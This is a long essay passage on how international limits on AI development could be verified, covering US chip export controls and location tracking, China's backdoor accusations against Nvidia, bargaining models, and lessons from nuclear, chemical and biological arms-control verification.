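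The Chip Security Act did not become law in 2025, and Washington has continued to rely on licences. In November 2026 Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could buy under licence. That week, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Rules about who may buy or rent a chip are easier to pass than rules requiring a device inside it, but a rule on overseas rental is hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are and who is using them.

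China objected early, on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export rules. Two weeks earlier Nvidia had said Washington would let it resume H20 sales. The regulator told Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks and submit documents. It cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

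Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor that would give others remote access or control. In a 5 August post that also addressed Washington, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have neither backdoors nor "kill switches", because a hidden way in would attract hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption hardware with a key held by the government. He wrote that features for finding a lost phone were different because the user controls them.

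In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and that customers could choose whether to install it. That choice met Reber's condition that the user stay in control, but a smuggler would not install it. The software could still help inspectors narrow a search. If smugglers held 10,000 of a million exported chips and the software were installed on 90 per cent of the rest, 109,000 chips would not report their location. About 9 per cent of those would be smuggled, compared with 1 per cent of all the exported chips.

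### Why a modest check met resistance

A location check reveals much less than an on-site inspection of a data centre would. As proposed, it could locate a chip only to within about a thousand kilometres. Several features of the American proposal made it harder to accept than one would expect from its technical content.

The check would have enforced an export ban that China had never agreed to. In an arms treaty, each side gains from being able to check the other. Here, American companies would have reported on foreign buyers to the American government, and China would have learned nothing in return. A more accurate check would only have enforced the ban better.

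The buyer also has no good way to confirm that a location feature does only what the seller claims without studying the chip's design and manufacture. A chip needs an outside connection to answer a remote server, and a suspicious government will ask what else could pass through it. Foster's proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting gave the regulator a concrete reason to connect tracking with remote shutdown.

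Nvidia, which would have to build the feature, had commercial reasons to oppose it. Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of its sales in 2022, according to Lawfare, an American law and security publication. Chinese customers who fear a remote shutdown can buy Huawei chips instead. Beijing may also have had a commercial motive for the accusation, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. These motives don't show that the security concern was insincere, but they would remain even if engineers fully resolved it.

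In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices into some shipments of AI servers to find out whether resellers were diverting them to China. Such tracking needs nobody's consent and can help build a criminal case, but it covers only shipments that investigators already suspect.

### What governments, employees and experts have asked for

Trump agreed to the alert system in September but, according to The Straits Times, was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent went further in November, arguing that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi has sounded more open to restraint. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that he said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears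 that it threatens humanity.

Beijing also regulates AI more heavily at home. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, and many must pass a security assessment. These rules show that the Chinese government is willing to monitor AI companies, but not that it would let Americans do so.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response.

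The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined these claims in August. It found empirical support for the first, though it was unsure how much automation would speed up progress, and thought the other two rested more on qualitative argument. It also noted that the letter did not justify its claims in any detail and was general enough to cover many different policies.

Requests for tools are easier to support than requests for limits, because employees who disagree about whether to slow down can agree that the government should be able to do so. IFP's proposals take the same approach. The organisation wants a consortium of government and industry to build test hardware and a fully verifiable data centre, and prize competitions to attract new ideas. It also wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, a topic that neither government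 has put on the published agenda. IFP also proposes steps that do not need Chinese consent, such as having intelligence agencies monitor foreign computing and improving government records of where American chips are sold.

Outside checks on AI companies have long had wide support among experts. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices, and 98 per cent of respondents agreed that leading companies should have third parties audit their models. The question did not mention foreign auditors or specify what an auditor would see, so the result is weak evidence of support for power meters or network taps. People who study AI safety may also be more willing to let outsiders inspect a company than the officials who would have to sign a treaty.

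### Bargaining power and monitoring design

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. On this view, better monitoring would not persuade Beijing to sign, because Beijing would object to staying behind. By contrast, researchers who want to build verification tools first expect that more governments would consider a limit if they could confirm that others were keeping it.

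In AI, neither government has offered the other a limit on training or computing power, so neither has had to refuse a check on one. If monitoring were the main obstacle, they would probably have proposed a limit and then disagreed about how to check it, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear tests in 1963. The record so far therefore fits Goldstein and Salib's view better. It does not show that throttling would work, though, because Washington, which has the bargaining power, has never publicly offered to ease chip controls in return for a limit and has shown little interest in such a deal.

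American leverage may be shrinking too. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy more advanced chips, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that Washington had got little in return for chips that China did not want. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports of Chinese orders for more than two million H200s, which would suggest strong demand. By November 2026, however, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" while China tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If Chinese buyers turn down the chips, threatening to withhold them gives Washington less leverage. AI Frontiers also discusses selling chips in a way that keeps a fixed American advantage in computing power. That may be sensible trade policy, but in a pacing deal it would be close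 to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that pressure and monitoring work best together. In their terms, throttling reduces what the other state would get if a deal collapsed. In the earlier example with a prize of 10 for successful cheating, the watcher needed a 0.88 chance of detecting cheating in each period. Suppose that throttling would lower the other state's payoff from a collapse by 1 and leave the watcher's unchanged. The surplus from the deal then doubles from 1 to 2, while the prize, which is the gap between what a successful cheat gets and what a collapse would leave it, rises only to 11. The required chance of detection therefore falls to 0.44. In general, it is about 0.88 divided by the surplus, so more pressure lowers it but never to zero. Pressure cannot sustain the deal without monitoring, because a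 state that tries to cheat and fails goes unnoticed and keeps the benefits of the deal, and one that succeeds already has the new weapons.

Throttling can also make cheating less likely to succeed, because a state with fewer chips would need longer to build a dangerous model in secret. If the chance of success in each period fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and nothing else changed, the required detection probability would fall from 0.88 to about 0.36. But a government can withhold chips effectively only if it knows where they go. Location checks would therefore strengthen American leverage, which gives Beijing another reason to resist them.

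### Telling one refusal from another

A government may refuse a check because it reveals too much, or because the government does not want the limit that the check would enforce. A sealed computer or a neutral inspector might resolve the first objection but will not resolve the second. A less revealing monitor could even strengthen the second objection, because the government would lose its excuse for refusing. Governments have reason to present opposition to the limit as concern about security, since that sounds better than a wish to keep racing.

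Anthropic's redactions are a fairly clear case of the first kind, because the company had asked for outside evaluators. The disputes between states are harder to classify.

| What a party resisted or left out | Evidence that exposure was the problem | Evidence that the limit was the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks (Beijing) | Fear of remote access and shutdown | The check would enforce export controls that Beijing opposes |
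| Mandatory features inside chips (Nvidia) | Fear that hackers would exploit a hidden way in | Possible loss of Chinese customers |
| A definition of reportable incidents (both governments) | A report could expose a weakness in a leading model | Neither side has explained the omission |
| Limits on AI development (United States) | No check was on offer to refuse | Trump wanted to preserve American leadership |

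Negotiators could learn whether China objects more to the export controls or to the exposure by changing one at a time. They could keep the controls and offer a check that reveals less, such as a jointly built location system that covers chips in America as well as exported ones. If Beijing still refused, its main objection would probably be to the controls. Or they could keep the check and relax the controls, for instance by promising that location data would never lead to a shutdown or a lost licence. If Beijing accepted, that would suggest it could tolerate the exposure. Washington would face the same test if the other side asked to locate chips in American data centres.

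## Earlier agreements that turned on inspection

Neither Washington nor Beijing has fully explained why it resists particular checks on AI. Governments have released many of their papers on older disputes, so researchers can compare the reasons officials gave in public with those they gave one another. The nuclear test ban talks are a good place to start, because by 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were only four inspections a year apart.

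### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear test in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. A test deep underground may release none, so distant stations can detect only its seismic waves, which resemble those of a small earthquake.

In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. They had records of one contained underground test, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, the only criterion they accepted was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so every station should record an upward movement first, while an earthquake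 should produce a downward one at some stations. The scientists proposed about 170 monitoring posts and expected them to identify 90 per cent of events as large as a 5-kiloton test. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

More tests that autumn convinced American officials that the task was harder. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The true number turned out to be about zero. One source of error was the formula that converts a test's yield in kilotons, Y, into a seismic magnitude, m:

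m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The table applies it to magnitude 4.75. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above that size.

| Source of the constants | a | b | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate, 1959 | 3.90 | 0.67 | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada test site, 1981 figures | 3.92 | 0.81 | 10.6 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, 1992 figures | 4.45 | 0.75 | 2.5 kilotons |

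The limit would have held Soviet tests to about a quarter of the yield of American ones, but none of the negotiators knew this. An early hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported waves as strong as those from a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation did not accept the report because it lacked supporting details. Other errors would have helped a country hide a test. When the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device about 350 metres underground in New Mexico in 1961, analysts relying on the seismic data placed it 130 kilometres down, deep enough to be classified as an earthquake.

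Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the Americans wanted to inspect one in five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such events a year, which implied 12 inspections, while the American estimate of about 100 implied 20. Moscow offered three inspections in August 1960, according to a chronology in Time, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

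In autumn 1962 Dean met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York. Dean insisted afterwards that he had said eight to ten inspections. The Soviet side said it had understood two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy in December to accept. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, corrected the number and offered any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only for the sake of agreement. U.S. and Soviet officials then met ten times in January 1963, until the Soviet side ended the talks. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, add that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides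 had agreed on how inspections would work.

That condition mattered as much as the number of inspections. Kuznetsov had offered "invitational" inspections, and Dean could not tell from the wording whether inspectors would have a right to carry them out. Dean also thought three inspections a year would amount to one, because Washington would never dare use its last and would face an argument over each of the others.

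By August 1962 better data had cut the expected number of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year. At one inspection for every five events, that justified two or three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev had offered. His offer was somewhat less adequate than this suggests, because the Americans had by then dropped the 4.75 threshold and wanted to detect smaller tests too, and small earthquakes are more common.

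Suppose a year brought 15 unidentified events and inspectors always recognised a test when they visited one. If one event was a secret test, three random visits would find it with probability 0.20 and seven with probability 0.47. If four were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 0.64 and 0.95. The extra visits would have added considerable assurance, although a government planning a series of tests would have faced a high risk of detection even with three.

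Khrushchev's stated fear of spying was sincere. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The fear also had some basis, since Burr and Montford find that American officials valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

Some American opponents objected to the ban itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the country needed an energetic programme of tests in all environments to stay ahead. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive treaty could have won enough votes in the Senate even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow. According to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, Western governments also worried that a poorly checked ban would set a bad precedent.

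In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, and finished the text in ten days. The treaty does not mention verification. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By then the Pentagon was already preparing larger underground tests.

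### Who decides how much doubt is tolerable

Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley relies on, argues that deciding how much checking is adequate is a political matter. Instruments can show what a monitor is likely to miss, but the parties must agree with each other, and within their own governments, on whether to accept those gaps.

Gallagher's example is the dispute over muffled nuclear tests. In 1959 Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of 300. That March a panel under Lloyd Berkner put the likely reduction at a factor of about ten, but Romney still told Congress in 1963 that it could be 200. If monitors could identify any ordinary test above 1 kiloton, a factor of ten would let a cheating country hide a 10-kiloton test, which is smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and a factor of 200 would let it hide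 a 200-kiloton test.

Opponents of a ban had sound theory to support the larger factors, while supporters could point to the difficulty of digging the cavity. American engineers planned a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig, even though they did not need to keep the work secret.

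Experts who agreed on what monitoring could detect still disagreed on whether it was enough. In 1962, a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze judged that the proposed system could detect tests in volcanic rock down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons. Nitze objected that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons design with smaller tests. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted that a treaty carried some risk but thought the risk without one was greater. Nitze compared the treaty with perfect compliance and McNamara compared it with no treaty, so better seismology would not have resolved their disagreement.

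American officials later used the words "adequate" and "effective" for a similar division. Plan A follows the "adequate" standard of the 1970s in tolerating a small share of hidden chips, because the test is what a cheat could do with them. Under the Reagan administration's "effective" standard, which did not excuse trivial violations, one undeclared cluster above the legal size would count against the whole agreement even if it could never train a dangerous model.

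Coe and Vaynman think that accounts like Gallagher's give domestic politics too much weight. In their view, hawks at home are hard to satisfy only because rivals refuse the intrusive checks that would reassure the hawks, and rivals refuse because those checks reveal too much. The test-ban record partly supports both views. Better access might have won over senators who doubted the monitoring, but it would not have persuaded the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep testing.

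A developer could hide a training run by disguising it or spreading it over many small sites, much as a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in an underground cavity. The experiments on disguising training in a power meter's readings measured both whether the disguise works and how much overhead it adds. Negotiators in 1963 had no comparable figure for the overhead of muffling a test in a cavity.

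### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman look for the same conflict between checking and exposure in three other settings. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Satellites and spies could not have shown that the weapons and active programmes were gone. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the 1991 war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

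United Nations inspectors could have found out whether Iraq still had banned weapons, but Saddam relied on the places they needed to see for his own safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Meanwhile the United States was encouraging coups, and the CIA had placed its own people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

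Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have admitted the inspectors, and there would have been no war, if it could have proved it had disarmed without endangering its security. They show that thorough inspection was technically possible, since the American-led Iraq Survey Group later carried it out, but that group worked under an occupying army. Their conclusion also assumes that Washington would have stopped trying to remove Saddam once it was sure he had no weapons of mass destruction.

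The great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, neither of which provided for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty judged that it would soon hear of any new one. It admitted that it might miss small excesses in tonnage, but did not think they mattered.

Attempts to limit armies and aircraft failed. Conscripts returned to civilian life as trained reserves, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this, since Allied supervisors had checked Germany's compliance after 1919. France insisted on inspection, but Britain refused. Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how little Britain had, it would stop trusting the British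 promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The warship limits restrained spending on one kind of weapon for over a decade, while countries kept building up other arms. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centres might have a similar effect, because developers could shift their work to whatever it left out.

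During the Cold War the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile numbers failed when Moscow rejected the inspections it required. The first SALT agreement succeeded eight years later without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Using declassified intelligence estimates, Vaynman and Volpe find that Soviet missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the two used the same boosters and launch sites, so even a clear photograph could not show which was which. By the 1970s the missiles sat in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. This change would have helped verification even if satellite cameras had not improved.

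The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on inspectors. These missiles moved on trucks at night, so satellites could not count them. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, the two sides agreed to much more limited inspections. Each would admit inspectors to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet political leadership had concluded that the military's secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence. American negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and signed anyway. The American administration had demanded "effective" verification, but accepted something close to "adequate" once it wanted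 the treaty and its own secrets were at stake.

### Between missile silos and biotechnology

Vaynman and Volpe compare older technologies by how much their military and civilian forms look alike and how widely each technology is used. Their comparison helps show where AI fits among these technologies.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Spread through military and economy | What governments agreed |
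|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos, 1970s | Easy | Narrow | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships, 1920s and 1930s | Easy | Wide | Limits that spies and newspapers could check |
| Nuclear fuel plants | Hard | Narrow | Regular international inspection |
| Spacecraft since 1970 | Hard | Wide | No limits on anti-satellite weapons, after three rounds of talks |
| Biotechnology since the 1950s | Hard | Wide | A ban without a verification system |

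Countries may fear inspections less when the technology being inspected is narrow, as in the nuclear case. When West Germany considered inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal reactor technology. They did not mention any risk to the army, because a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that Bonn was not building a bomb.

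A ban on anti-satellite weapons was hard to verify because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was a civilian vehicle but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections a ban would need might expose sensitive information about other American systems.

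Daley places large AI data centres between silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can often find a big cluster because, like a silo, it is a fixed installation. Its use is harder to identify, as with a fermenter, which looks much the same whether it is producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI is more pessimistic, partly because it concerns software, whose purpose lies in code that satellites cannot see. They also left components such as microprocessors out of their 24 cases. Most of what they excluded would count as both hard to tell apart and widespread, and no treaty limits any of it. They do not treat this as support for their theory, because states had little reason to want such limits.

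Where a data centre falls on these scales is partly a choice. Soviet missiles became easier to verify when the military stopped sharing launch sites with the space programme. Keeping military AI on separate computers, as *The Manhattan Trap* suggests, might also make large training clusters easier to verify.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans have had no known major failures. Governments also accepted disclosures that would once have seemed unthinkable. Nearly all revealed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker argues that checks on AI chips could become about as acceptable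 if engineers first found secure ways to inspect a chip without reading its data, and if governments set up a limited system early.

The record is good but thin. Only a few attempts at serious cheating are known, and undiscovered violations would not appear in it. Under weaker systems, international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including Iraq's before 1991.

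Chips resemble nuclear material in that inspectors can count them and few suppliers make the best ones. But inspectors who account for all of a country's chips learn much less about its AI than they would learn about its weapons by accounting for all of its uranium and plutonium. Those materials are rare and radioactive, and acquiring them is the hardest part of building a bomb. The same chips can serve a hospital or an army, and they train better models each year. Chip inspections may also expose more secrets, because a nuclear plant is separate from most of a country's other secret work, while a shared computing cluster may also be used by the military.

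The value of a lead also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. Daley notes that some nuclear treaties rested on rough parity and on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. Under those conditions, one more missile changed little. If leaders believe that a few months' lead in AI could last, they have no such balance to preserve. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger prize also means that inspections can leak less, so belief in a decisive lead makes it more important that checks reveal little.

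### The case that aims matter more than checks

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to keep, and that no inspection scheme can bridge this difference. The strategist Colin Gray held that arms control works best when it is needed least, since friends can agree easily but have no reason to. Trachtenberg's main example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American officials expected it to make Moscow less interested in building more large missiles, but the greatest Soviet build-up followed.

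*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) reaches a related conclusion without the hostility to treaties. Both sides must be open to a deal in principle before verification matters, and leaders will not be open to one while the consequences of failure seem minor. Cold War governments began serious talks only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. If one side is eager for a deal, its rival may also demand concessions on other issues in return for signing. Similarly, Beijing can decline to answer hotlines precisely because Washington values them.

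The timing of the 1963 treaty fits Weisiger's account, since the talks revived after the Cuban missile crisis even though underground tests were no easier to tell from earthquakes. But fear did not produce a comprehensive ban. Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted one but still could not agree on inspections.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply to the sceptics that rivals have signed agreements in bad times as well as good, including the 1987 missile treaty, which came during tense relations. Cheating did not always end cooperation either, since Washington negotiated that treaty while Moscow was violating two earlier ones. Egel and Vaynman agree that each side must see a benefit, but say this is often not enough, because governments that want a limit may still be unable to reveal what verifying it would require.

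Trachtenberg's explanation works best where a government rejects the limit itself, as Germany and Japan eventually did with the warship treaties. It does not explain the position of interwar Britain, which feared what inspection would reveal to France, a country it had promised to defend. If two governments agree to limit AI, they may have a similar fear, because allies and investors as well as rivals would read the inspectors' results.

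## Whether weakly verified agreements grew stronger

A government that fears what inspectors would learn may still accept a light check, and its partners may agree to one in the hope of adding stricter checks later. The staged path in MIRI's draft depends on those stricter checks being added. Older treaties offer some evidence on whether this happens. Several began with little checking and later allowed inspectors, others never allowed them, and one had thorough inspections and lost them.

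### Nuclear safeguards, 1959 to 1997

Safeguards are the reports, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. They began in 1959 with one research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the agency's board extended them in 1961 to small reactors and to particular items that a country had received from abroad. A country was still allowed to keep any other nuclear material away from inspectors.

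The 1961 rules called for a review after two years. Broader rules followed in 1965, and the agency extended them to plants that separate plutonium from used fuel in 1966 and to plants that make new fuel in 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. A committee of nearly 50 countries drafted a model agreement for these safeguards in nine months and 82 meetings.

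For the next two decades, inspectors mostly checked the accounts at sites governments had declared. In its statement for 1986, the agency reported no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of the material under safeguards. The statement did not cover Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was then under way at undeclared sites.

The agency already had some authority to look further. The negotiators of the model agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to material that governments reported, and the agreement allowed "special inspections" at other places. But the agency had no procedures for finding a programme with no obvious link to declared sites, and no information that pointed to a particular building. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wide powers from the UN Security Council uncovered Iraq's work on enrichment and bomb design. In February 1992 the board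 reaffirmed the right to special inspections. The agency invoked that right in North Korea a year later. North Korea refused, and the board declared it in breach of its agreement.

The agency's staff then sorted possible remedies by whether they needed new consent. Under existing agreements, inspectors could take environmental samples at declared sites, arrive unannounced and analyse more kinds of information. Wider declarations and access to places beyond the declared sites needed new consent, so they went into a new legal text, the Additional Protocol. The board approved its model version in 1997.

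Each country decides for itself whether to sign the protocol, so it has spread slowly. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force at the end of 2024. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard, according to Hiroshima for Peace. After a country signs, inspectors still have to assess whether all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. A European Union statement to the IAEA's board in 2026 noted that they had concluded this for 75 countries and were still working towards that conclusion for 63 others.

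Verification can also stop after it has been strengthened. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the agency still has no access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and cannot verify what became of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under American threats of attack. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. These objections reflect the fear behind Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, that openness helps an adversary attack.

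### From satellites to inspectors

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited long-range missiles in 1972, they relied on satellites and other national technical means to verify compliance. The idea of matching verification to what Moscow would tolerate was older. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher traces it to an early-1950s State Department committee led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, which recommended modest limits and enough verification to catch major violations.

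Inspections began in the summer of 1988, 16 years after the first missile treaty, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An American team visited a Soviet missile base. On the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START*, a Soviet team landed in California to inspect sites there and in three other western states. The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles, where each side had more at stake.

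The 1972 agreements did not build political support for stronger ones. Gallagher finds that they provoked a backlash from Americans who claimed that Moscow was using arms control to lull the West while it gained superiority. The critics took office with Ronald Reagan in 1981. That November the administration proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles altogether. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, attributes the proposal partly to the need to win money from Congress for new weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev surprised the proposal's supporters by accepting it in 1987.

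Soviet views of secrecy had changed in the meantime. Egel and Vaynman note that earlier leaders had feared military exposure and had also thought that openness to Western audiences would make Soviet citizens doubt the system's authority. Once Gorbachev's government gave that second fear less weight, inspections became possible in a few years.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the limit but did not ratify the treaty, because they disagreed about how to measure a test's yield. A test of a given yield produced a stronger seismic signal at the main Soviet site than in Nevada. By the 1992 figures for the Soviet site, a legal 150-kiloton test there produces a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada figures to that signal would estimate about 470 kilotons and report a gross violation.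 American officials had corrected for part of this difference, but the Reagan administration still charged that Moscow had probably broken the limit.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that specialists from US and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The United States wanted to use Corrtex, which calculates a bomb's yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that December that each side could use either method on one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) announced that the first would take place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a second near Semipalatinsk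 in September.

The experiments succeeded, and the treaty was then ratified on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Van der Vink and Paine (*Science & Global Security*, 1993) found that the renegotiation had also changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. But the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before ratification, so the much better checks came too late to measure any Soviet test under the treaty.

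### Two weapons bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without any inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union expanded a secret biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979, an anthrax leak from one of its military plants killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Members had agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but for decades fewer than half of them sent any.

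From 1995 a group of member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol with mandatory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations on suspicion. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch determined cheats and would expose biological defence work and commercial secrets. That September the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model germ bomb and a small production plant for defensive research, which suggests that the concern about exposure was real. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans that autumn, but the administration did not change its position. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up.

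Talks on compliance and verification began again in December 2022, when the members set up a working group. Two years later the group failed to agree on a package that would have made the talks permanent. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how the system would work.

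The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, began with some of the strongest checks in any treaty. Inspectors routinely visit weapons sites and chemical plants. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop it. No member requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century. A government that requests one has to accuse another publicly, may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

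Inspections are easier to use when they carry no accusation. New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports 328 inspections between February 2011 and the start of the pandemic in 2020. The two countries together made about 36 a year, nearly their full quota. The inspections discussed in 1963 would each have followed a suspicious event, which is partly why Arthur Dean doubted that Washington would use them all.

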